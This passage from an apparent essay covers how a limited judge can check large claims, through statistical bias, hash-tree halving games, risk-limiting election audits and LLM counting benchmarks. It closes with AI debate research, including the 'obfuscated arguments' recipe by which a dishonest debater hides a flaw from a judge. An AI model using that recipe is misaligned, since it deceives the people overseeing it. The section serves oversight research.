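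However, nobody can prove that a particular string needs a long model. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues explain in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) that this follows from Chaitin's limit on proofs about description length, because a string that needs a long model must itself have a long description. Natural data such as measurements of swirling fluids look like good candidates, but perhaps someone with unlimited computing power could generate them from a few physical laws and a starting state.

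### Structure visible to a limited observer

Finzi and colleagues therefore limit the computing time, considering only programs that can calculate the probability of the data and generate similar samples within a fixed number of steps T. Among these they choose the program P that minimizes the two-part total |P| + E[log<sub>2</sub> 1/P(X)], where X is the data and E is an average over the data that might have arisen. The length |P| of the chosen program is the *epiplexity* of the data, a measure of the structure that an observer with this much computing time can extract. The second term, the *time-bounded entropy*, measures what still looks random to that observer.

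A good pseudorandom generator, which expands a short secret key into a long stream of bits, illustrates the difference. Like the encrypted file of zeros, the stream has a short description, but an observer without the key cannot, in a realistic amount of time, predict its bits any better than coin tosses. Finzi and colleagues proved that such a stream has time-bounded entropy almost equal to its length and epiplexity of almost zero.

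Finzi and colleagues estimated both quantities by training neural networks. At each step, the network predicts the next piece of data before learning from it, and the loss is the number of bits still needed to specify that piece given the prediction. Adding up how far the loss exceeds its final level at each step gives a rough measure of how much the network has absorbed. This measure is small for random data, because the loss never falls, and for very simple data, because the loss falls immediately and then stays flat. They call this method a heuristic. They also used a slower, more rigorous method, which usually ranked datasets in a similar order but gave figures several times smaller.

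In one experiment, networks had to predict the outcome of applying one of three equally short rules 48 times to a row of black and white cells. The networks soon learned to predict every outcome of rule 15, made no progress on rule 30, and kept improving slowly on rule 54, for which epiplexity was high. Among equal amounts of web text, chess games and small images, the text had the most epiplexity and the images the least. More than 99 per cent of the information in the images was random at that level of computation, mainly the exact values of pixels. Even in the text, structure made up only a tiny fraction of the information.

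More computing power usually reveals more structure, but it can also make the best summary shorter. When Finzi and colleagues let networks work through rule 54 step by step, the measured epiplexity fell abruptly once the networks had enough computation. They could then apparently use the rule itself, whereas networks with less computation had to learn a growing collection of shortcuts about recurring shapes and their collisions. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) describes a related effect, in which someone who sees only the price paths from a market simulator may have a lot to learn, but most of it can disappear once they have the simulator's code.

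Epiplexity measures how much structure there is, and Finzi and colleagues stress that the structure may have no bearing on a given task. *Compositional Objectives* (2026), which builds on their idea, found that how well an observer can predict a learned representation may not match how useful it is to a later learner. The proven results are also weaker than the experiments suggest. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, Finzi and colleagues proved only that some data have epiplexity that grows with the logarithm of their length, which would be a few dozen bits for a very large file. The evidence that ordinary data need long models comes from what networks have learned so far, and someone may yet find a shorter model.

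### Twelve thousand small effects on height

Scientists have looked hard for a summary that predicts height from DNA, and the one they found is long. Yengo, Vedantam and colleagues (2022), in *A saturated map of common genetic variants associated with human height*, combined 281 studies with up to 5,380,080 participants. They tested 1,385,132 common variants, places where people often differ by a single letter of DNA, and found 12,111 with nearly independent associations with height. To predict a person's height, one multiplies each variant's estimated effect by the number of copies the person carries and adds up the results.

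In people of European ancestry, who made up three quarters of the participants, this sum accounted for about 40 per cent of the variance in height, or an average of about one part in 30,000 for each variant. In other populations the sum accounted for roughly 10 to 20 per cent. Yengo and colleagues checked the results against 49,160 people in Estonia. That sample was far too small to confirm most of the variants one at a time, so they compared the whole set of estimated effects and found a correlation of 0.93 between the two samples for variants that were not rare. A judge can have good grounds for trusting the list as a whole without being able to verify most of its entries.

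If height is a weighted sum of variants plus normally distributed noise, the data have a sufficient statistic of fixed size. It consists mainly of the association of each variant with height and the correlation between every pair of variants, and it has the same number of entries for a thousand people as for five million. But 1,385,132 variants form nearly a trillion pairs. In practice, Yengo and colleagues combined tables of associations from the separate studies. They estimated the correlations from about 350,000 Europeans, which they acknowledge is not ideal for a study of several populations.

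The list of variants also became longer as the evidence accumulated. Yengo and colleagues reanalysed three earlier studies and parts of their own data in the same way:

| Largest number of people | Variants found | Share of the genome near them |
|---|---|---|
| 130,010 | 240 | 0.5% |
| 241,724 | 633 | 1.4% |
| 695,648 | 2,794 | 5.8% |
| 1,632,839 | 4,867 | 9.7% |
| 2,502,262 | 7,020 | 13.6% |
| 4,080,687 | 9,863 | 18.4% |
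| 5,314,291 | 12,111 | 21.6% |

Adding more people brings diminishing returns, however. Going from 2.5 million to 4 million people added 2,843 variants but less than 2.7 percentage points of accuracy. About a quarter of a million people were enough to show which broad biological processes matter. So a short summary of the evidence can describe what kinds of genes affect growth, but predicting a particular person's height requires a very long one.

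More recent work has not shortened the list. *Whole-genome sequencing analysis of anthropometric traits in 672,976 individuals* (2026) compares the 40 per cent from the 12,111 variants with an estimated total heritability of about 80 per cent, and looks for some of the rest among rare variants. *Joint modeling of whole-genome sequencing data for human height* (2026) fitted tens of millions of variants together and reached an accuracy of about 46 per cent. Yengo and colleagues had already reached 44.7 per cent among Europeans with a score that used about 1.1 million variants. The gain is therefore small, although the two studies had separate test groups. *Joint modeling* concludes that understanding such traits will require a joint analysis of hundreds of millions of variables in millions of people.

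The average height of the two parents is a much shorter predictor. In a test on 981 families, it accounted for 43.8 per cent of the variance in the children's heights, about as much as the score with 1.1 million variants. But it gives the same prediction for all siblings, while the scores based on the shorter lists of variants could explain about a third of the variance in height between them.

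## Looking for errors that no single item shows

The height score is much less accurate for people without European ancestry, who were a minority of the study's participants. This could happen even if all the DNA was read correctly, so a judge could check the participants' records one by one, find no errors, and still not notice the difference in accuracy.

Whether such errors matter depends on the claim. If the registry's director says only that 501,000 of the million patients on file recovered, the records only need to be correct and correctly counted. But people usually want such a total for something else, such as deciding whether most patients who get the treatment recover. The records then stand in for patients who are not on file. They may do this badly because they share a cause, so that a million of them carry much less information than a million independent observations, or because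 patients with one outcome were more likely to end up on file.

### Items that share a cause

Suppose each patient has an even chance of recovery on average, but a shared factor, such as the strain of the disease circulating that year, typically raises or lowers everyone's chance by five percentage points. Any two patients then have the same outcome 50.5 per cent of the time instead of 50 per cent, which is a correlation of 0.01. Nobody would notice this by reading files.

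Averaging over many patients cancels out their individual luck, but not the strain. If n items each have variance σ<sup>2</sup> and every pair has correlation r, their average has variance (σ<sup>2</sup>/n)(1 + (n − 1)r). The *effective sample size* is the number of independent items whose average would be equally variable:

n<sub>eff</sub> = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

A million records with r = 0.01 have an effective size of about 100. The share of recoveries is uncertain by about five percentage points, rather than the 0.05 points that a million independent records would give, so we can infer almost nothing about next year's patients from a figure of 50.1 per cent. More records would not help, because the effective size can never exceed 1/r, or 100 here. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) derives limits of this kind for sources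 whose errors are correlated.

Survey statisticians call the denominator the design effect, and use it when they interview people in clusters. PlasmoGenEpi's *The Design Effect* describes the extreme case where everyone at a site is alike, so the effective sample size is just the number of sites. Correlation within clusters reduces the effective sample size much less than a cause that affects everyone. If the million patients came from a thousand hospitals of equal size, and were correlated only within hospitals, at 0.01, they would be equivalent to about 91,000 independent patients, and adding hospitals would keep raising that figure.

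Correlation within hospitals is also easier to find, since the judge can compare one hospital with another. A cause that affects every record can't be detected from those records alone. A million patients from a year with a mild strain look exactly like a million independent patients who each had a 55 per cent chance of recovery, and the judge could tell them apart only with records from other years.

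The same formula applies to opinions. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine language models from seven families a thousand questions about whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The right answer was the one that most of 100 people had chosen. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes, and adding more similar models could never raise that above 2.6. All nine agreed on 319 questions, but were right on only 90.9 per cent of these. If their errors had been independent, unanimous answers would have been right 99.99 per cent of the time.

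Using more accurate models does not solve the problem. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked models which of two responses was better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, were each right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. By the formula, the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Combining six leading models with five weaker ones raised the effective number to 3.8, but the larger panel's majority vote was slightly less accurate than that of the three alone. The effective number measures how much the judges repeat one another, which is only part of what makes a panel reliable. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a panel of 21 model configurations was equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes but still did better than any of its members.

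### How the items got into the data

Independent records can mislead too, if patients who recover are more likely to enter the registry. Suppose two million people received the treatment and half of them are on file. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived an exact formula for how far an average over the recorded cases differs from the average over everyone:

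error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ.

Here f is the fraction of the population on record, σ is the standard deviation of the quantity across the whole population, and ρ is the correlation across the population between being on record and the value of the quantity. Meng calls ρ the data defect correlation. He describes ρ as data quality, the factor containing f as data quantity, and σ as problem difficulty. The formula holds however the data arose, provided the recorded values are accurate. It follows by algebra from the fact that the error equals the covariance between being on record and the value, divided by f.

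In the registry, f is one half, so the middle factor is 1, and σ is about 0.5. If ρ is 0.05, the registry's figure is 2.5 percentage points too high. The true share of recoveries is then 47.6 per cent instead of 50.1, so most patients did not recover. This would happen, even with every record true, if about 53 per cent of the patients who recovered got into the registry, compared with 48 per cent of the others.

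A random sample of approximately f/(1 − f) divided by ρ<sup>2</sup> patients would give an equally accurate estimate. For the registry, that is 400 patients. Meng points out that with the same correlation, data on half of all eligible American voters, about 115 million people, would also give an estimate no more accurate than a random sample of 400.

Random selection works so well because it keeps ρ very small, around one divided by the square root of the population. Meng compares it to tasting soup, where one spoonful is enough for a pot of any size if someone has stirred it well. When people decide for themselves whether to answer, ρ need not shrink as the population grows. Using a large survey from the 2016 presidential election, Meng estimated a ρ of about −0.005 for support for Donald Trump. Even with a correlation that small, 2.3 million answers would give about as accurate an estimate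 as 400 random ones. The usual margin of error would be tiny, because it depends on the number of answers, but it would surround the wrong figure.

Estimating ρ requires comparing people on record with people who aren't, and the data include only the first group. Meng could estimate it only because the election results showed how people actually voted.

### A quarter of a million answers a week

The vaccination campaign of 2021 gave researchers another chance to measure ρ. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was counting first doses of COVID-19 vaccine while several surveys were asking adults whether they had had one. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*, compared three of these surveys with the official count:

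| Survey | Typical number of answers | Whom it invited | Overestimate by mid-May 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | 250,000 a week | Active Facebook users | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 a wave | Households with an email address or mobile number on file | 14 points |
| Axios-Ipsos | 1,000 a wave | A panel recruited by post, with tablets and internet access for members who had none | 4.2 points |

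In April, the Facebook survey's estimate of national uptake was no more accurate than one from a random sample of fewer than ten people. Its margin of error was too narrow to see on a graph. The wider margins of the Axios-Ipsos survey included the CDC's figure in 10 of 11 waves. Bradley and colleagues allowed for errors of up to 10 per cent in the CDC's count, but errors that large would not explain gaps of 14 or 17 points.

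Education is part of the explanation. About 39 per cent of American adults had no more than a high-school education, compared with only 21 per cent of the Facebook sample, even after weighting, and people without a degree were less likely to have been vaccinated. But the Household Pulse corrected for education and race, and its estimate was still 14 points too high. Bradley and colleagues suspected that political allegiance and rural residence played a part, and neither large survey adjusted for them.

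Smaller surveys are not always more accurate. Bradley and colleagues looked at three more surveys of small to medium size, and two also missed the CDC's figure. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* found that 24 of 34 German surveys significantly overestimated vaccination among adults under 60.

The Facebook survey's designers, Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), replied to an earlier version of the study in *Big data, big problems*. They agreed that their figures for uptake were too high, but said that they had built the survey to detect changes and compare places. A roughly constant bias does little harm to either use. They calculated that ranking the states by vaccination rate as well as their survey did would take a random sample of nearly 4,000 people for late March and 15,000 to 20,000 by summer. They also noted that some of the error may come from people misreporting their own vaccination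 rather than from who answers the survey.

So one dataset can have an effective size of ten for one question and thousands for another. But the designers' defence depends on the bias staying constant, and for national uptake it didn't. The survey's error grew from a few percentage points in January to 17 in May, so the survey also exaggerated how fast vaccination was rising.

### Trials that nobody published

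In a scientific literature, the items are studies, and readers can combine only those that authors and editors choose to publish. Antidepressants are an unusually well-documented case, because companies seeking approval for a drug in the United States must report all their mid- and late-stage trials to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) compared the FDA's files with the journals. For 12 older drugs, the average advantage over placebo was 0.41 standard deviations in the journals and 0.31 in the files, so the journals made the drugs look about a third more effective than they were.

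For four newer drugs, the figures were 0.29 and 0.24. All 15 trials that the FDA considered positive appeared in journals as positive. Of the other 15, seven appeared with their disappointing results, six never appeared, and two appeared only in a joint paper that reanalysed them and emphasized a favourable result.

A reader of the journals might look for missing trials with a funnel plot, which charts each trial's result against its precision. If small trials with poor results are missing, the chart usually looks lopsided. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* applied this test to the older drugs, for which 23 of the 74 trials had no published results. None of the charts looked lopsided, so only someone who had the FDA's list could see that trials were missing.

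### Branches for what the items cannot show

Repeatedly splitting a total in half exposes a false count of primes, but it does not catch these errors. If every record is true and the sum is right, every smaller count is right too, so an opponent who knows that the registry favours patients who recovered would find no false count to challenge. An argument tree for the claim that most treated patients recover therefore also needs branches on how patients entered the registry, whether the records share a cause that could change the total, and what is missing.

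The best support for the branch on how the evidence was gathered is a record of random selection. The record includes the full list of patients, the random draw, and the number of drawn patients whose outcomes were recorded. A judge can check this without knowing any medicine. Random invitations aren't enough if many people ignore them, as the Household Pulse survey shows. An outside benchmark such as the CDC's count can then reveal that a survey is unrepresentative, but a survey that matches the benchmark on one question may still be unrepresentative on others.

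Past errors can also help correct new estimates. Chooi (2026), in *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*, studied a 60,000-person survey from the 2024 presidential election. Each state's sample estimated Trump's share only as accurately as a random sample of 12 to 22 voters would. Correcting the estimates with the average ρ from 2016 reduced the typical error from 13 percentage points to 5. Chooi cautions that this worked because ρ had changed little in eight years, and that it might not work next time.

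To check whether the items are independent, the judge can trace them to their sources and compare groups that do not share a source. If the items are verdicts, she can test whoever gave them on a small set of cases with trusted answers and see whether they make the same mistakes. Hossain and colleagues did this with about 1,100 cases. They also found that when errors were concentrated in a few of the judges they tested, the average correlation could fall even as the majority vote became less reliable.

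To find out what is missing, the judge needs a list of studies made before the results were known. The FDA's files are one example, and public registers of trials are meant to serve the same purpose. Some journals go further and decide whether to accept a study before anyone has run it. But registers work only if people use them. Turner and colleagues reported that journals were still publishing many unregistered trials and that over $5 billion in fines for breaking the reporting rules had not been collected.

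Without such a list, the judge can still work out the lowest and highest possible figures. If 501,000 of the million patients on file recovered and nothing is known about the other million, the share of all patients who recovered could be from 25 to 75 per cent. Chooi cites a similar calculation for an opinion poll with a reported error of about 3 per cent. Allowing for any possible view among people who did not respond raised the error to about 49 per cent.

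### Whether the expert comes back

The tree was meant to free a limited judge from relying on an expert's overall impression, but these branches seem to need one again. Someone has to decide whether recovery could affect registration, or which trials belong on the list. Much can depend on such decisions, as in the antidepressant study. Turner and colleagues included a broad range of doses in their main analysis of the newer drugs. When they kept only the doses that the FDA had clearly approved, the average effect was 0.33 in both the journals and the files, and the exaggeration disappeared. In the dispute over the Facebook survey, two expert teams looked at much the same figures and disagreed about what the survey was good for.

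But the branches give the expert a much narrower question. Suppose 900,000 of the million patients on file had recovered. If only half of all two million patients recovered, those who recovered must have been nine times as likely to enter the registry as those who hadn't. A judge without medical training can ask what could cause such a difference and check whether the proposed cause was present.

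A registry of a million patients could show 501,000 recoveries even if only half of all two million patients recovered. This would happen if 50.1 per cent of the patients who recovered entered the registry, but only 49.9 per cent of the others did. No expert could rule out such a small difference by thinking about how hospitals work. Picking the million patients at random would make it very unlikely. Chance would typically move the share who recovered by only about 0.035 percentage points, so a result 0.1 points above half would be good evidence of a real majority.

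## Checking a total by splitting it or sampling it

Suppose the judge accepts that the registry holds the right patients and only wants to know whether 501,000 of its million records show a recovery. She can check any record by opening it, but she has time to open very few. She can either let an opponent of the claim guide her to an error in the count or open records at random.

### Halving a disputed count

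In a hard case, the director says 501,000 but the true figure is 500,999 because he misread one record. A judge who opens one record at random has a one-in-a-million chance of finding the mistake.

A critic who has recounted the whole file can lead the judge straight to the error. The director has to split his total between the two halves of the file, and he reports 250,600 recoveries in the first half and 250,400 in the second. The critic counted 250,600 and 250,399, so he disputes the second half. The director splits its 250,400 into 125,100 and 125,300. The critic counted 125,099 and 125,300, so he disputes the 125,100. After ten rounds they are arguing about fewer than a thousand records, and after twenty about one, which the director counted as a recovery. The judge has checked twenty additions by then, and the only record she has to read is this one, which shows that the patient did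 not recover.

As with the count of primes, when a total is wrong, at least one of its halves is always wrong too and can be disputed. A director whose total is right can split it truthfully every time, so a false objection wastes twenty rounds but does no other harm.

Computer scientists call the director and the critic *provers*, meaning powerful parties that the judge does not trust. *Refereed Learning* (2025) traces research on a weak judge with competing provers, one of them honest, back to 1988, and notes that a protocol of this kind is now used commercially.

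### What the halving game requires

The records have to stay the same throughout, because a director who could edit the last record just before the judge opened it would always win. The judge can prevent this by asking for a fingerprint of the file before the game starts. A hash function turns any file into a short string, often of 256 bits, and nobody can feasibly find two files with the same string. To build a *hash tree*, or Merkle tree, the director hashes every record, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and continues until only one hash is left, the root, which is all the judge needs to keep.

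*A scalable verification solution for blockchains* (2019) explains how the holder of the data can prove that a record sits at a given place in the tree. He hands over the record and the neighbouring hash at each level, which for a million records means twenty hashes, or 640 bytes. The judge recomputes the hashes up the tree and compares the result with the root. *Light Clients for Lazy Blockchains* (2022) proves that in a similar game an honest challenger defeats any false claim with overwhelming probability, as long as nobody can find two inputs with the same hash. But the root shows only that the records have not changed since the director computed it, and they may already have been false or unrepresentative then.

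The total also has to be the sum of its parts. The number of different patients in the file isn't the sum of the counts for each half, because a patient who appears in both halves would be counted twice. The median length of stay isn't a sum either, but the director can restate it as two counts. A median of nine days means that at most half the patients stayed for less than nine days and at most half stayed for longer.

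For other quantities, the parties can argue about the steps of the program that computed the answer. *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* (2022) describes how to summarise a computer's entire memory at any moment by the root of a hash tree. The parties search for the first step after which their roots differ, and the judge carries out that one step herself. For a program of a trillion steps, the search takes about forty rounds.

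The hardest requirement to meet is an honest critic who recounts everything. He can't tell which half contains a single error if he has read only part of the file. A critic who guessed at every split would reach the bad record about once in a million games, which is no better than opening one record at random. A critic in league with the director would lead the judge to a true record. Recounting also takes a lot of work, and if the director is nearly always right, the critic will rarely find an error. *A scalable verification solution for blockchains* rejects the assumption that there will be even one trusted challenger, because a network whose members all act out of self-interest may not contain one.

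### Sampling ballots until the evidence is strong enough

Election officials can check a result without such a critic by drawing paper ballots at random. In a *risk-limiting audit*, they keep drawing until the sample gives strong evidence that the reported winner really won. If the sample never does, they count every ballot by hand, and the hand count replaces the reported result.

*Auditing Elections* defines the *risk limit* as the largest chance that the audit will fail to correct a wrong outcome, meaning one that a full hand count would reverse. With a risk limit of 5 per cent, a wrong outcome has at least a 95 per cent chance of leading to a full hand count. The risk limit is not the chance that the announced winner lost, which also depends on how often machines get elections wrong.

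According to Verified Voting's *RLA Methods* (2020), every such audit needs ballots that voters marked on paper, a secure chain of custody, and a manifest that lists each container and the number of ballots in it. The manifest and chain of custody serve roughly the same purpose as the registry's hash tree. People must then read randomly selected ballots, so that nobody can steer the audit away from a problem. For Pennsylvania's audit in November 2026, ten state employees took turns rolling ten-sided dice on a livestream to produce a 20-digit number that determined the selection, according to the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Department of State Begins Risk-Limiting Audit of 2026 General Election* (2026).

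The simplest kind of audit is *ballot polling*, in which officials look only at the votes on the ballots they draw. *RAIRE* (2019) sets out a widely used method called BRAVO, which keeps a running score that starts at 1. The audit stops when the score passes 1/α, where α is the risk limit, so a limit of 5 per cent requires a score of 20. In a race between two candidates, let m be the reported *margin*, which is the winner's share of the votes minus the loser's. Each ballot for the winner multiplies the score by 1 + m, and each ballot for the loser multiplies it by 1 − m. Each factor is the probability of that vote under the reported result divided by its probability under a tie, as for the biased coin.

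To see why this limits the risk, suppose the race was a tie. The score then behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with one dollar and plays a fair game. His chance of ever reaching 20 dollars is at most one in 20, because otherwise he would come out ahead on average. If the announced winner actually lost, the game is worse than fair, so the same limit holds.

### The cost of a close race

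If the reported result is right, a fraction (1 + m)/2 of the ballots raise the score and the rest lower it. Its natural logarithm therefore rises with each ballot by an average of

((1 + m)/2) ln(1 + m) + ((1 − m)/2) ln(1 − m) ≈ m<sup>2</sup>/2.

It has to reach ln(1/α), so the average number of ballots is about

2 ln(1/α) / m<sup>2</sup>,

which *DiffSum* (2015) also gives as the estimate for BRAVO. At a risk limit of 5 per cent, this comes to about 600 ballots for a margin of 10 per cent, 60,000 for 1 per cent and 166,000 for 0.6 per cent. The coin that lands heads with probability 0.503 corresponds to a margin of 0.6 per cent. A million tosses gave 18 units of evidence for its bias, and an auditor needs only three.

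The formula does not include the number of votes cast, and that number makes little difference unless the sample is a large share of the votes.

These figures are averages. *Bernoulli Ballot Polling* (2018) estimates that a first sample of the average size is enough only a little more than half the time, and that officials need two to four times as many ballots for a 90 per cent chance of finishing after one sample. *ClipAudit* (2017) points out that if the true result is closer to a tie than to the reported result, a BRAVO audit will typically end in a full recount, even if the right candidate won.

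Auditors can do much better if the machines have kept a record of how they read each ballot. In a *ballot-level comparison* audit, officials draw a ballot at random, read it, and check the machine's reading of that same ballot. Anyone can add up the machine's readings, so if they match the announced totals, the outcome can be wrong only if the machines misread enough ballots. One misreading changes the difference between two candidates by at most two votes. A wrong outcome therefore requires misreadings on at least m/2 of the ballots, and the chance that n random ballots include none of them is at most

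(1 − m/2)<sup>n</sup> ≈ e<sup>−nm/2</sup>.

This falls to α when n is 2 ln(1/α)/m. The number of ballots needed now grows as 1/m instead of 1/m<sup>2</sup>, so if the officials find no errors, a margin of 1 per cent takes about 600 ballots instead of 60,000.

In November 2026, the winner of the Texas Senate race led by nearly 1.2 million votes out of about 10 million (Houston Public Media, *Texas Secretary of State launches first-of-its-kind audit of U.S. Senate election*, 2026). Three statewide races in Kansas were far closer (HPPR, *Kansas officials certify November election outcomes after close-race audits tweak totals*, 2026). The two formulas give the following sample sizes at a 5 per cent risk limit, with the registry added for comparison. These are not the sizes of the audits the states carried out.

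| Claim | Items | Margin | Ballot polling | Ballot-level comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas, US Senate | 10 million | 12% | 420 | 50 |
| Kansas, governor | 1.119 million | 0.99% | 61,000 | 600 |
| Kansas, attorney general | 1.119 million | 0.62% | 158,000 | 970 |
| Kansas, secretary of state | 1.119 million | 0.50% | 239,000 | 1,200 |
| Registry, most patients recovered | 1 million | 0.20% | 1.5 million | 3,000 |

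Texas had about nine times as many votes as Kansas, but its Senate race would need only a tiny fraction of the ballots.

Comparison audits require preparation that the formula leaves out, because officials must be able to match each paper ballot to the machine's reading of it. Rhode Island estimated from a trial that this preparation took about six times as long as the audit itself, and it used ballot polling for the 2020 presidential election. Where machines report only totals for each batch or precinct, officials often count whole batches by hand, which takes many more ballots. Stark (2023) developed a way to check individual ballots against such totals. He estimated that auditing a presidential election in California this way would take about 70 ballots, compared with 26,700 if officials counted whole batches.

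### What states do

In 2017 Colorado became the first state to carry out risk-limiting audits statewide, and most of its counties compare individual ballots with the machines' readings of them. KUNC's *Colorado certifies November election results; nearly 2.74 million ballots cast* (2026) reports that the state's audit of the November 2026 election, in which 2,738,648 people voted, confirmed the results before the state certified them.

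Georgia faced a much harder case in 2020, when about 12,000 votes out of five million separated the presidential candidates. At that margin, ballot polling would have taken about a million ballots on average. Officials instead counted all five million by hand and confirmed the winner. During the hand count, a few counties found several thousand ballots that they had left out of the first count.

In Kansas, the audits of the three close races in 2026 changed fewer than 100 votes in total. HPPR quotes the state's elections director as saying that every discrepancy came from a voter marking the ballot oddly, for example by circling a name. Checkers can also make mistakes. When Wyoming counted 5 per cent of its ballots by hand, one county found ten discrepancies, and its auditors traced all ten to the hand counters, according to Wyoming Public Media's *23 counties confirm machine tabulator accuracy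 after hand count audit* (2026). So even with ballots, a person can settle nearly every item exactly, but not all of them.

### Choosing between an opponent and a sample

Both methods work even if the list of records is incompressible. Halving takes twenty rounds whether the registry shows 501,000 recoveries or 900,000, and it can test the exact figure, which no modest sample can do. But it works only if the critic is honest and able to recount the file. It also makes no allowance for small mistakes, so a director who misread one record in a million can lose the game even though most patients did recover.

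Sampling requires only a random draw and access to the records, without a critic, and when the majority is large, a very small sample is enough. For the registry's narrow majority, polling would take more draws than there are records, so the judge might as well read them all. She would do better to ask the director for his coding of each patient as recovered or not, check that the codes add up to 501,000, and compare 3,000 of them, chosen at random, with the patients' original notes. If she found no errors, she could accept at a 5 per cent risk limit that most patients on file recovered, though she still wouldn't know whether the exact figure was 501,000 or 500,990.

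### How well language models count

If the records are written in ordinary language, someone has to read each one before counting it. A language model could do this for the director or the critic, so it matters how well models can total many records.

*Oolong* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) builds a test from short texts that are easy to classify one at a time, such as messages that are either spam or not. The model receives a long list of them and has to say, for example, how many belong to a category or which category is the most common. A numerical answer that is off by one scores 0.75, and each further unit of error multiplies the score by 0.75. On lists of 8,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), Gemini 3 Pro scored 91 out of 100, GPT-5 scored 86 and GPT-5.2 scored 62. At 128,000 tokens, or roughly 2,000 text messages, they scored 62, 46 and 23.

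The models had more trouble finding the relevant items and adding them up than reading individual messages correctly. When Bertsch and colleagues supplied the correct category next to each text, scores rose by between 1 and 11 points. Some models also left questions unanswered. At 256,000 tokens, GPT-5.2 attempted only 32 per cent of the questions, and Gemini 3 Pro used up its reasoning allowance on 45 per cent of them before it answered.

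An obvious remedy is to let an ordinary program do the adding. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) stored the long text outside the model and had the model write a program that cuts the text into pieces, calls a language model on each and combines the answers. On one part of Oolong, this raised GPT-5's score from 44 to 56. On a harder task that required comparing nearly every pair of entries, the score rose from 0.1 to 58, and to as much as 76 when the called models could divide their own pieces in turn. On Oolong, the score of an open model, Qwen3-Coder, rose from 36 to 48 with one level of calls but fell to 26 with two, because the model often made programming mistakes that spread through the calls.

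Later systems have improved on these results. In *Recursive Agent Harnesses*, Lumer and colleagues (2026) gave each called model its own files and tools, and tested the system on lists of up to four million tokens. With this system, GPT-5 scored 81, compared with 64 for a recursive language model and 59 for a model that received the whole text at once. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 90. Numerical answers were still a weak point, and GPT-5 averaged 69 on them.

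Training also helps. *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab, 2026) found that models trained to divide short tasks could often apply the same method to much longer ones. On questions about long transcripts of a role-playing game, the open model Qwen3.8-27B scored 21 alone, 33 with recursion, and 43 to 50 after various kinds of training. A weaker model, Qwen3-30B, scored slightly lower with recursion than without it until it received similar training.

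None of these systems comes close to finding one wrong record in a million, as the critic must in the halving game. Recursive division also differs from that game because nobody disputes the answers, and an error in one piece passes unnoticed into the total. But if a program saves the model's label for every record, the judge can audit the labels. Suppose the model labels 60 per cent of 10,000 letters as complaints, a margin of 20 per cent. If the labels add up correctly and the judge finds no mistakes in about 30 letters chosen at random, she can accept at a 5 per cent risk limit that most of the letters are complaints.

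## Checking a conclusion when every item calls for judgment

Almost anyone can decide in half a minute whether a letter is a complaint, but some judgments need an expert and take much longer. Suppose a health agency wants to know whether most of the 99 published papers on a treatment support it. For each paper, an expert has to decide whether the methods are sound and whether the results really favour the treatment. The judge, who is such an expert, could assess any one paper in a day, but she doesn't have time for all 99, and she couldn't write a rule that would let a computer do it for her.

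Theorists model her judgment as an *oracle*, a source that answers yes or no to any question but whose workings nobody can inspect. They measure the work a check takes mainly by how many questions the checker must ask the oracle. The same model covers a large database in which one can only look things up.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

The critic in the halving game could recount the file, so he always knew which half of a false total was wrong. In other arguments, a critic may be sure that the conclusion is false but unable to find the mistake. Barnes and Christiano encountered this while running debates between people in front of human judges, and in *Debate update* (2020) they called it the *obfuscated arguments problem*.

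Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that its publishers made by multiplying two secret primes. A fast test shows that the number is not prime but does not reveal its factors. A dishonest debater claims that it is prime and offers two sub-claims, that it has no prime factor below some number X and that it has none above X except the number itself. His opponent knows that at least one of these is false. If she could always tell which, she could narrow the range until she found a factor, but nobody knows how to do that in a reasonable time, so she has to guess. The debate will almost certainly end at a number that isn't a factor, and the judge will see no mistake.

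The honest debater can offer a proof that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater can reply that the proof contains a mistake, although he can't say where. If the judge checks a few steps of each argument, she will find no mistakes in the honest argument and almost certainly none in the dishonest one.

Barnes and Christiano doubted that this example would cause trouble, because the honest debater might convince the judge that finding factors is much harder than finding errors in the proof. They worried more about their physics debates, which included questions about icebergs, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. As far as they could tell, every physics question they were studying allowed a false argument that looked just like an honest one. They had not tested systematically whether other experts could find the flaws.

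In their recipe for such arguments, the dishonest debater picks a sub-claim that is probably true if his answer is right, and about as likely to be true as false if his answer is wrong. He argues that it supports his answer, then defends it with further sub-claims chosen the same way. After many rounds, either he is defending something true or he has collected so many false assumptions that he can easily defend a false answer.

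Barnes and Christiano concluded that we can trust a large argument only if, were it wrong, a random search would find a flaw. That requires the argument to be either small enough to search or so robust that it can only be wrong in many places at once. An argument like Peirce's cable could meet this condition however many fibres it has, but a long chain of reasoning could not, because one bad link is enough to break it.

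### Asking the critic for probabilities

A critic who can't locate a flaw may still be able to estimate how likely each part is to contain it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026; first published in 2025) builds a protocol around this idea. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into sub-claims. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. Alice then picks a sub-claim whose probability she thinks is wrong, and they repeat the process with it until they reach an item the judge can decide.

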